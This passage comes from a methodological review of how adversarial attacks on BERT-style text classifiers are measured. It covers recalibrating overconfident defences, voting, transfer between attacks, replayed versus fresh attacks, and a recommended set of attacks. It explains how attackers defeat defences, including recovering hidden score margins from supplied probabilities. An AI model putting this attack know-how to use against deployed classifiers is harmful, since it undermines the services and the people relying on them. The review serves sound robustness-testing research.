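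This remaining gain of 8 points is the main evidence that the method works. The recalibrated models also gained 10.1 points under PWWS, 14.1 under DeepWordBug and 3.4 under BAE, and lost 1.0 point of clean accuracy. The TextFooler result varied by 4.6 points between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the models gained under all four attacks. Training an ordinary model for twice as many epochs gave no gain under TextFooler.

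Raina and colleagues also tested the high-temperature model on adversarial examples found by attacking the ordinary model. It classified 46.9% of them correctly, so this was a weaker attack than attacking the recalibrated model itself. They did not report directly searching for the most damaging temperature on these models, which would be a stricter test.

They combined the method with four kinds of adversarial training and found gains under every attack that the training had not used. Under TextFooler, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.6% with PGD, from 19.5% to 25.2% with FreeLB and from 22.4% to 26.9% with augmentation. The comparison may be uneven for FreeLB and augmentation, because their starting figures exactly match those for models trained without gradient normalisation, whereas the high-temperature models used it.

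The gains do not extend reliably to other datasets. The table shows recalibrated accuracy under TextFooler for DeBERTa trained with gradient normalisation as its only defence.

| Training temperature | Rotten Tomatoes | QNLI | AG News, all training texts | AG News, 10,000 training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 20.7% | 29.5% | 32.3% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 18.9% | – | 38.3% |
| 20 | 23.1% | 20.2% | 23.5% | 38.3% |
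| 100 | 24.8% | 23.0% | – | 30.3% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 21.3% | – | – |

On QNLI, the best result was 23.5%, at a temperature of 50. That is 2.8 points above the result at a temperature of 1, which varied by 3.2 points between runs. On AG News, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under attack by 6 points with the full training set and raised it by 6 points with about a tenth of the texts. Raina and colleagues have no explanation for this. A larger training set gives the model more updates to increase its margins, so the number of updates may matter as well as the temperature.

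### What the 43.3% on SST-2 can show

TTSO++, the winner of the 2025 benchmark, is a variant of this method. With two labels, its temperature stays between 10 and 10.35, so it should distort confidence about as much as TTSO, which uses a fixed temperature. Wang and Lin contradict themselves about the purpose of adjusting the temperature. They write in one passage that uncertain texts should get a lower temperature, but their formula and a later passage give these texts a higher one.

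Wang and Lin do not report recalibrating at test time. They say both methods are robust because they correct overconfidence and so counter the illusion of robustness. This misreads the earlier study, in which high-temperature training roughly doubled accuracy under attack, but recalibration removed most of the gain.

The two studies can be compared on Rotten Tomatoes because both trained models at a temperature of 10 and ran TextFooler with its default settings. The table gives accuracy under attack.

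| Base model | Raina and colleagues, recalibrated | Gain (points) | Wang and Lin, not recalibrated | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.0% → 25.9% | 4.9 | 3.9% → 35.3% | 31.3 |
| RoBERTa | 17.0% → 22.0% | 5.0 | 6.8% → 42.4% | 35.7 |
| DeBERTa | 18.8% → 23.2% | 4.4 | 9.9% → 47.8% | 37.9 |

Neither study explains why the undefended models differ by 9 to 17 points, so the gains are not strictly comparable. Even so, a gain of about 5 points after recalibration makes a real gain of more than 30 points unlikely.

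The query counts also suggest a stalled search. On SST-2 with RoBERTa, TextBugger needed an average of 49 queries against ALS, a form of label smoothing, and 102 against TTSO. ALS kept 52.5% accuracy and TTSO kept 56.8%, a small difference that should not double the number of queries. A stalled search may raise the count because it keeps no swaps, so the text stays close to the original and more replacements for later words pass the similarity check.

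The 43.3% accuracy therefore shows that TextFooler finds far fewer errors in TTSO++ than in undefended BERT (6.6%) when it uses the probabilities as supplied, but not how many adversarial examples remain. If a fifth of the gain were real, as on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200, TTSO++'s accuracy would be about 14%, close to the 15.5% that ALS reached. This estimate is rough because the dataset, base model and temperature all differ.

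Running the attack again on recalibrated models would show whether a gain comes from distorted confidence. This would need no new training, and it should include every defence in the benchmark, since label smoothing and flooding also change the classifier's confidence.

### Votes and averaged scores

Defences that combine many altered copies of a text can hide the same information by counting votes. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms in each copy, and voting raised its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.8% to 78.6%. Li and colleagues attribute this increase to the vote being nearly unanimous.

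Suppose all 100 copies favour the correct label by a margin of about 2, and a word swap lowers this to 1.5. The averaged score falls, but the vote is still 100 to 0.

If this explanation is right, voting should matter less when the copies differ more. The results for RanMASK, which hides random words, are consistent with this prediction.

| Defence | Averaged scores | Votes | Difference (points) |
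|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 |

With 90% of the words hidden, each copy contains a different handful of words and the copies often disagree. A swap can then change a few votes, and the attack can use those changes to guide its search. Voting also reverses the order of the two versions of RanMASK, since hiding 5% of the words is much worse than hiding 90% with averaged scores but much better with votes.

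When a vote is unanimous, adjusting the temperature cannot recover the margins, because voting has already discarded them. A tester can instead run the attack on the averaged scores and then give the altered texts to the voting classifier. This last step is necessary because the two versions may disagree about some texts. Li and colleagues report results for each version separately, so the true robustness of the voting version is unknown.

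### When the attacker sees only labels

A defender could object that many real services return only a label, so an attacker has no scores to recalibrate and the higher figure may be closer to what happens in practice. Li and colleagues expect voting to strengthen a defence considerably because it forces the attacker to work from labels alone. They still recommend averaged scores for research because the literature lacked effective attacks on voting.

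The objection is reasonable for a particular service, but the protection then comes from hiding the scores, which any classifier can do. An undefended model that returns only labels would also stall TextFooler. A fair comparison would have both SAFER and undefended BERT return only labels, but the 2021 benchmark does not include one. The undefended DeBERTa reached 54.4% with a small temperature, which suggests that much of SAFER's 78.6% could be achieved without any defence.

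An attacker without scores can also find adversarial examples on a different model and submit them. When Raina and colleagues did this with their ordinary DeBERTa, DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.5% under TextFooler's texts, compared with 56.5% under a direct attack and 18.4% after recalibration. Hiding the scores therefore protected against this simple method. Other attacks use only labels, including one from 2021 that Wang and Lin cite, and a defence that relies on hidden scores needs testing against them.

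If a service returns probabilities instead of labels, an attacker may be able to undo the protection. When both probabilities are given in full, the attacker can recover the score margin from their ratio, since ln(p₁/p₂) = m/T, and then apply any temperature. This fails only if the probabilities have already rounded to 1 and 0. A researcher comparing defences always has the raw scores, so has no reason to rely only on the figure an outsider would get.

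### Checklist

1. Report the average probability of the predicted label, on clean and on altered texts, for every defence and for the undefended model. Values near 100%, or near an even split between the labels, call for particular care.
2. Recalibrate every model on validation texts, including the undefended one, and confirm that its average confidence has moved away from the extreme. If it has not, search directly for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage.
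3. Run the attack again, test the altered texts on the original classifier, and rank the defences by the lower of the two accuracies.
4. For a defence that votes, attack the averaged scores and test the altered texts on the voting version.
5. If the intended service returns only labels, hide the scores of every model in the comparison and use an attack designed for labels.

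## Whether a gain carries over to other attacks

A defence can pass the recalibration check and still help only against the attack used to test it. A real attacker can switch to other synonyms, to typos or to a full rewrite of the text. A gain therefore matters more if it also appears under attacks not used in training.

### Measuring carry-over

For a defence that trains on texts from one attack, the carry-over to another attack is

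carry-over = gain in accuracy under the untrained attack / gain in accuracy under the trained attack

A value of 1 means the defence helps equally against both attacks, and 0 means it doesn't help against the new one.

Raina and colleagues added texts altered by DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typos, to DeBERTa's training data for Rotten Tomatoes (MR). The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over three training runs.

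| Attack | No defence | With DeepWordBug's texts | Gain (points) | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (trained) | 20.11% | 37.43% | 17.3 | – |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 26.11% | 5.7 | 0.33 |
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 22.36% | 4.5 | 0.26 |
| BAE | 31.39% | 34.74% | 3.4 | 0.19 |

Between a fifth and a third of the gain from training on DeepWordBug texts carried over to attacks that swap whole words. In the same study, PGD, which trains on no attack texts, gained 6.3 points under PWWS, 2.1 under TextFooler and 2.3 under BAE. Against these three attacks, training on DeepWordBug texts gained at most 2.4 points more than PGD.

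When the augmentation is combined with a training temperature of 200, the carry-over ratios rise to 0.56 for TextFooler, 0.68 for PWWS and 0.34 for BAE. This rise comes from the temperature, and the augmentation adds almost nothing. A model trained at the same temperature without any DeepWordBug texts did almost as well under all four attacks. Even under DeepWordBug, it reached 35.2% after recalibration, compared with 36.4% for the combination.

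The ratio can also mislead when the new attack is weak. Meng and colleagues trained BERT on AG News with their own word-swap attack, which raised accuracy under that attack by about 62 points. BAE succeeded on only 17.9% of texts before the training, so complete immunity to BAE would have added 17 points, a ratio of 0.27. The actual ratio was 0.11. The training removed 76% of the trained attack's successes and 40% of BAE's, which makes the carry-over look much better. Both measures are worth reporting.

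### Training on word swaps

Yoo and Qi claim that A2T training also defends a model against "other types of word substitution attacks". They tested this with four attacks that were not used in training. The table shows how well the gain carried over to three of them, along with the results of Meng and colleagues and the DeepWordBug case. The gains for the two word-swap methods are calculated from the published clean accuracies and attack success rates. SNLI is a dataset in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

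| Trained attack | Dataset | Gain under trained attack (points) | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | MR | 17.3 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| A2T | MR | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| A2T | SNLI | 33.9 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A2T | IMDB | 28.8 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Meng and colleagues' attack | IMDB | 43.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Meng and colleagues' attack | AG News | 61.9 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

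In both studies, about half of the gain on IMDB carries over to other attacks. On MR and SNLI, which have short texts, at most a third carries over, and often almost none.

Yoo and Qi support their claim by noting that attack success fell in all but five of their tests across two base models, four datasets and two versions of the training. For A2T itself, success fell in 30 of 32 tests, but 12 of the falls were smaller than 4 points, and most of those are within sampling error. All eight falls on IMDB were at least 8.7 points. Their data therefore support the claim for IMDB's long reviews, but only weakly elsewhere. Even on IMDB the claim is uncertain, because A2T training made TextFooler more successful there in Altinisik and colleagues' comparison.

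The limits on how many words an attack may change probably explain much of the difference between datasets. A2T may change at most 10% of the words, which is 20 words in an average IMDB review but two in a 20-word sentence. TextFooler has no such cap by default. Against undefended BERT on MR, TextFooler succeeded on 91.6% of texts and A2T on 20.9%, so A2T could never have produced most of TextFooler's successful adversarial texts for training.

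The fourth attack, PSO, does not fit this pattern. It takes its replacements from a different database, HowNet, yet its carry-over was 0.91 on IMDB and 1.07 on MR. Yoo and Qi call this result surprising but do not explain it. On SNLI, the carry-over was only 0.08.

Whether a gain carries over also depends on where the attack gets its replacement words. On SNLI, training against ordinary A2T cut that attack's success rate from 53.3% to 15.6%. The success rate of the version that uses BERT's predictions barely fell, from 77.9% to 76.7%. Training against the BERT version cut that version's success rate to 37.1%, but ordinary A2T still succeeded 47.2% of the time. The classifier had apparently learned to resist particular replacement words much more than word swaps in general. SNLI is closer to QNLI than the other datasets in this study are, so a gain on QNLI under one attack needs checking with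 a different source of replacements.

The high carry-over from Meng and colleagues' attack to TextFooler on AG News may have the same cause. Their attack also starts from BERT's predictions, but it drops any word whose similarity to the original is below 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings, and TextFooler takes its synonyms from those same embeddings. The two attacks share these embeddings on IMDB too, though, and only half of the gain carried over there.

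Two attacks that use the same source of synonyms can also give opposite results about whether a model has become easier to fool. Turbal and colleagues trained BERT to detect hate speech and then gender bias, though not as a defence. A2T succeeded more often against this model than against one trained on gender bias alone (33.0% versus 25.4%), while TextFooler succeeded less often (64.1% versus 66.7%).

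### Attack by attack in the 2021 benchmark

Most of the defences that Li and colleagues compared do not train on attack texts, so they have no gain on a trained attack to divide by. Their gains still differ between attacks. The table gives each gain over undefended BERT, in points.

| Defence | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
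|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 32.4 | 32.4 | 14.6 | 35.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| FreeLB | 12.5 | 9.4 | 16.7 | 19.1 | 17.6 | 15.9 |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 19.5 | 19.8 | 15.7 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| RanMASK | 18.8 | 21.5 | 22.3 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 30.2 |

On AG News, FreeLB++ gains less than half as much under BERT-Attack as under TextFooler, and no more than ordinary FreeLB does under BERT-Attack. On IMDB, FreeLB++ gains about the same under all three attacks, while RanMASK gains more than twice as much under BERT-Attack as under either of the other two.

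Rank correlations show how far the attacks agree about all eleven defences.

| Pair of attacks | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler and TextBugger | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| TextFooler and BERT-Attack | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| TextBugger and BERT-Attack | 0.01 | 0.84 |

The defences rank in much the same order under TextFooler and TextBugger on both datasets. This is unsurprising if TextBugger took its replacements from word-embedding neighbours throughout the benchmark, as it did when Li and colleagues chose their limits. In that case, a defence's success against both attacks is little stronger evidence than its success against one.

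The defences rank in a different order on AG News under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to choose replacements. Part of this difference is noise, since nine of the eleven defences score between 39.1% and 45.0% under that attack. But sampling error does not explain why FreeLB++ leads augmentation by 12.9 points under TextFooler and trails it by 1.1 under BERT-Attack.

An attacker would aim for each defence's worst result. By that measure, FreeLB++ still ranks first on AG News with 41.8% accuracy, followed by augmentation with 38.6% and RanMASK with 37.9%, but its lead has shrunk to 3.2 points, which could be chance. On IMDB, FreeLB++ has 39.9%, followed by SAFER with 38.5% and DNE with 26.5%.

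Augmentation should do best against the attack that produced its training texts, so its results are hard to interpret without knowing that attack. Li and colleagues write that augmentation requires knowing the attack in advance, but they do not name it in their description of the experiments. The query counts on IMDB suggest an attack based on word embeddings, such as TextFooler. TextFooler needed 837 queries per review against the augmented model and 488 against undefended BERT, while BERT-Attack's count rose only from 412 to 437. If the texts came from TextFooler, the carry-over to BERT-Attack was 0.18 on IMDB and 0.81 on AG News, but otherwise both figures are meaningless.

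### When the defender does not know the synonyms

The gains from DNE, ASCC and SAFER may depend on the attacker using the same synonym list as the defence. Li and colleagues ran each method on AG News twice, once with the attackers' list and once with the defenders' own. For each attack, the last column gives the share of the gain over undefended BERT that remained when the method used the defenders' own list.

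| Defence | TextFooler, attackers' list | TextFooler, own list | Gain kept | TextBugger, attackers' list | TextBugger, own list | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 46% | 55.4% | 41.2% | 55% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 37% | 42.2% | 28.2% | 25% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 46% | 44.2% | 37.0% | 65% |

When defenders don't know the attackers' list of swaps, these methods lose between a third and three-quarters of their gain. The true loss may be larger, because roughly half of the defenders' swaps were also on the attackers' list, and a list with less overlap would probably protect less.

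Using the attackers' list also lowered clean accuracy slightly, by 0.5 points for SAFER and DNE and 0.9 for ASCC.

Li and colleagues want future studies to stop assuming that the defender knows the attack's list of replacement words, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues write that in practice a defender usually does not know which replacements an attack may make. Any defender can download the public resources that published attacks draw on, such as WordNet and the counter-fitted embeddings, but an attacker who learns that a classifier was trained on one public list can choose another. An attack like BERT-Attack has no fixed list, because its replacements depend on the sentence.

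Assuming a known list is still fair in some cases. A certificate covers a particular set of swaps, so a test of it has to use that set. A comparison among only DNE, ASCC and SAFER is fair if all three have the same list, although it doesn't show how they compare with FreeLB. The assumption is also reasonable when the variation is not hostile, for example when a company wants its classifier to treat British and American product names alike and can write down every pair. The result with a known list is useful as an upper limit, as long as it appears next to the result with an unknown list.

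The same reasoning applies to augmentation. If a model is trained on examples generated by TextFooler and then tested against TextFooler, its training data already reflects the attack's synonyms and search method. Its result should be compared with the known-list figures for SAFER and DNE, not with the result for a method trained without that information.

### Fresh attacks and replayed texts

Researchers can attack several defended models in two ways. A fresh attack searches for errors in each model separately. A replay generates the altered texts once, usually against an undefended model, and tests every defence on those same texts. Replays take far less computation, but they usually make a defence look stronger than it is, because the texts exploit another model's weaknesses.

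Yoo and Qi did both with A2T-trained BERT. Their raw figures are not directly comparable, because a replay includes only texts that had already fooled the undefended model. On MR, for example, the A2T model classified 32.0% of BAE's replayed texts correctly and withstood 48.5% of fresh attacks, so the replay looks harsher. But the undefended model had already withstood 47.4% of BAE's attacks, and those texts are missing from the replay. If u is the share that the undefended model withstood and r the accuracy on replayed texts, the replay result for all texts is about

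u + (1 − u) × r = 0.474 + 0.526 × 0.320 = 0.64

This assumes that the A2T model correctly classifies the texts on which the attack never caused an error. The table gives all results as the percentage of correctly classified texts that withstand the attack.

| Dataset and attack | Undefended, fresh | A2T, replayed | A2T, fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 15.0 | 94.9 | 34.0 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 12.5 | 90.5 | 29.1 |
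| IMDB, BAE | 39.5 | 86.9 | 53.3 |
| MR, TextFooler | 8.4 | 61.1 | 9.4 |
| MR, PWWS | 17.9 | 57.1 | 19.6 |
| MR, BAE | 47.4 | 64.2 | 48.5 |

Under TextFooler on MR, the replay suggests a gain of 53 points and the fresh attack a gain of 1.

The undefended BERT that Si and colleagues retrained also classified most replayed texts correctly, so most of the apparent gain in a replay may come from something other than the defence. Any replay therefore needs a second undefended model as a control.

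*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of decision models, shows that an attack can succeed much less often when its altered texts are replayed on other models, even when none of the models is described as defended. In a test on 50 SST-2 texts, changes made against one model, Jev, fooled it 93.9% of the time but fooled five other models only 65% to 78% of the time. Under the benchmark's stricter "checked" count, the success rate was 73.5% on Jev and between 17% and 39% on the others. With only 50 texts, the differences among the five other models are uncertain, but the attack clearly succeeded less often on them than on Jev.

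Meng and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT with one that had first been trained, without labels, to give attacked and original texts similar vectors. They tested each model on texts that TextFooler had generated against the other. On AG News, texts generated against the ordinary model fooled the model with extra training 19.7% of the time, compared with 55.0% in the reverse direction. They take this as evidence that the extra training made BERT more robust. However, a fresh TextFooler attack on the model with extra training still succeeded on 80.7% of texts, so the 19.7% figure greatly overstates the protection.

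On IMDB, adversarial texts made against one model and replayed on the other succeeded 22.1% of the time in one direction and 25.2% in the reverse. Three-quarters of the texts made against the more robust model failed against the ordinary one, even though a fresh attack on the ordinary model succeeds 99.0% of the time. On long reviews, a replay therefore seems to measure mainly how much two models differ.

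Replays are still useful when a fresh attack stalls, because they do not depend on the defended model's probabilities. Against the overconfident DDi-AT model, for example, replayed texts did slightly more damage than a direct attack without recalibration.

### Typos, rewrites and recent attacks

Tests with character-level attacks are less common than tests with word swaps. In Raina and colleagues' study, three defences that had not trained on typos gained more under DeepWordBug, which adds typos, than under TextFooler, which swaps words. PGD gained 5.9 points under DeepWordBug and 2.1 under TextFooler, and FreeLB gained 4.4 and 1.7. ASCC gained 6.7 under DeepWordBug but lost 2.7 under TextFooler, although it trains on synonyms. These gains are small, but they suggest that resistance to typos does not depend on training with typos.

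In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack that prepares its texts on other models and then sends at most ten of them to the target model. They ran it against undefended BERT, BERT trained on texts from HotFlip (an older gradient-based attack), and BERT with SHIELD, another defence. The table gives the attack's success rate on 500 texts from each dataset.

| Classifier | AG News | IMDB |
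|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 58.8% | 99.1% |
| Trained on HotFlip's texts | 33.3% | 85.4% |
| SHIELD | 47.1% | 97.9% |

Training on texts generated by HotFlip helped against an attack not used in training, much more on news items than on reviews. On IMDB, accuracy under that attack was about 13%, compared with about 1% for the undefended classifier. SHIELD barely improved accuracy on IMDB. The study does not report HotFlip's own success rate against these models, so how much of the gain carried over is unknown.

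These results also limit the rule that replays overstate a defence's strength, because a fresh attack with too few queries can overstate it even more. The new attack is a form of replay, but it chooses texts meant to fool other models, and it beat every fresh attack in the study. However, the fresh attacks had only 100 queries each. Under that cap, TextFooler succeeded on 7.1% of IMDB reviews, compared with 88.8% in the 2021 benchmark, where it used 488 queries on average.

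The cap also makes it hard to tell whether a defence works. With 100 queries, TextFooler's success rate on IMDB was 7.1% without a defence and 7.6% after HotFlip training, and DeepWordBug's rose from 16.5% to 22.3%. The training lowered the new attack's success rate by 14 points, but the results for TextFooler and DeepWordBug alone would make it look useless or harmful.

Results for attacks that rewrite or add whole passages come mostly from related tasks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. More training on simple edits or on HotFlip's swaps consistently improved resistance to several kinds of word swap, but neither PGD nor HotFlip training reliably helped when attackers inserted content. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent gains, and it sometimes made ranking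 models easier to fool with word swaps. If classifiers behave the same way, robustness to synonym swaps is weak evidence of robustness to added sentences.

### A minimum set of attacks

The evidence above supports using at least three fresh attacks with different sources of change, plus one replay.

1. **TextFooler**, which draws on word embeddings. Nearly every published comparison includes it, so it links new results to old ones.
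2. **BERT-Attack**, which draws on a language model's predictions. It changed the order of the defences on AG News more than any other attack in the 2021 benchmark.
3. **DeepWordBug**, for typos. TextBugger is a poor substitute when it uses word-embedding neighbours, because it then largely repeats TextFooler.
4. **A replay** of texts that fooled an undefended model, with a second undefended model as a control. This is a check for stalled searches and cannot replace a fresh attack.

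Every fresh attack should run on the recalibrated model, with enough queries to succeed against an undefended one. If a defence trained on one of the three attacks, or on its synonym list, that result should go in a separate column and be left out of the ranking. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla classifiers, has a suitable layout. It hardens models with paraphrases, back-translations or all its attack types together, then runs five attacks under one protocol, so readers can tell which results involve an attack the model was trained on.

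The main figure for each defence should be the share of texts that withstand all the attacks. This can be much lower than the share that withstand the strongest single attack. If 50% of texts withstand each of two attacks, anywhere from 0% to 50% may withstand both, depending on whether the attacks break the same texts. Researchers cannot calculate this share from published averages, so they need to record the outcome of every attack on every text.

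Defences for a service that faces paraphrased or padded texts also need testing against an attack of that kind. Such an attack can easily change a text's correct label, so people should check a sample of the altered texts before counting the result against any defence.
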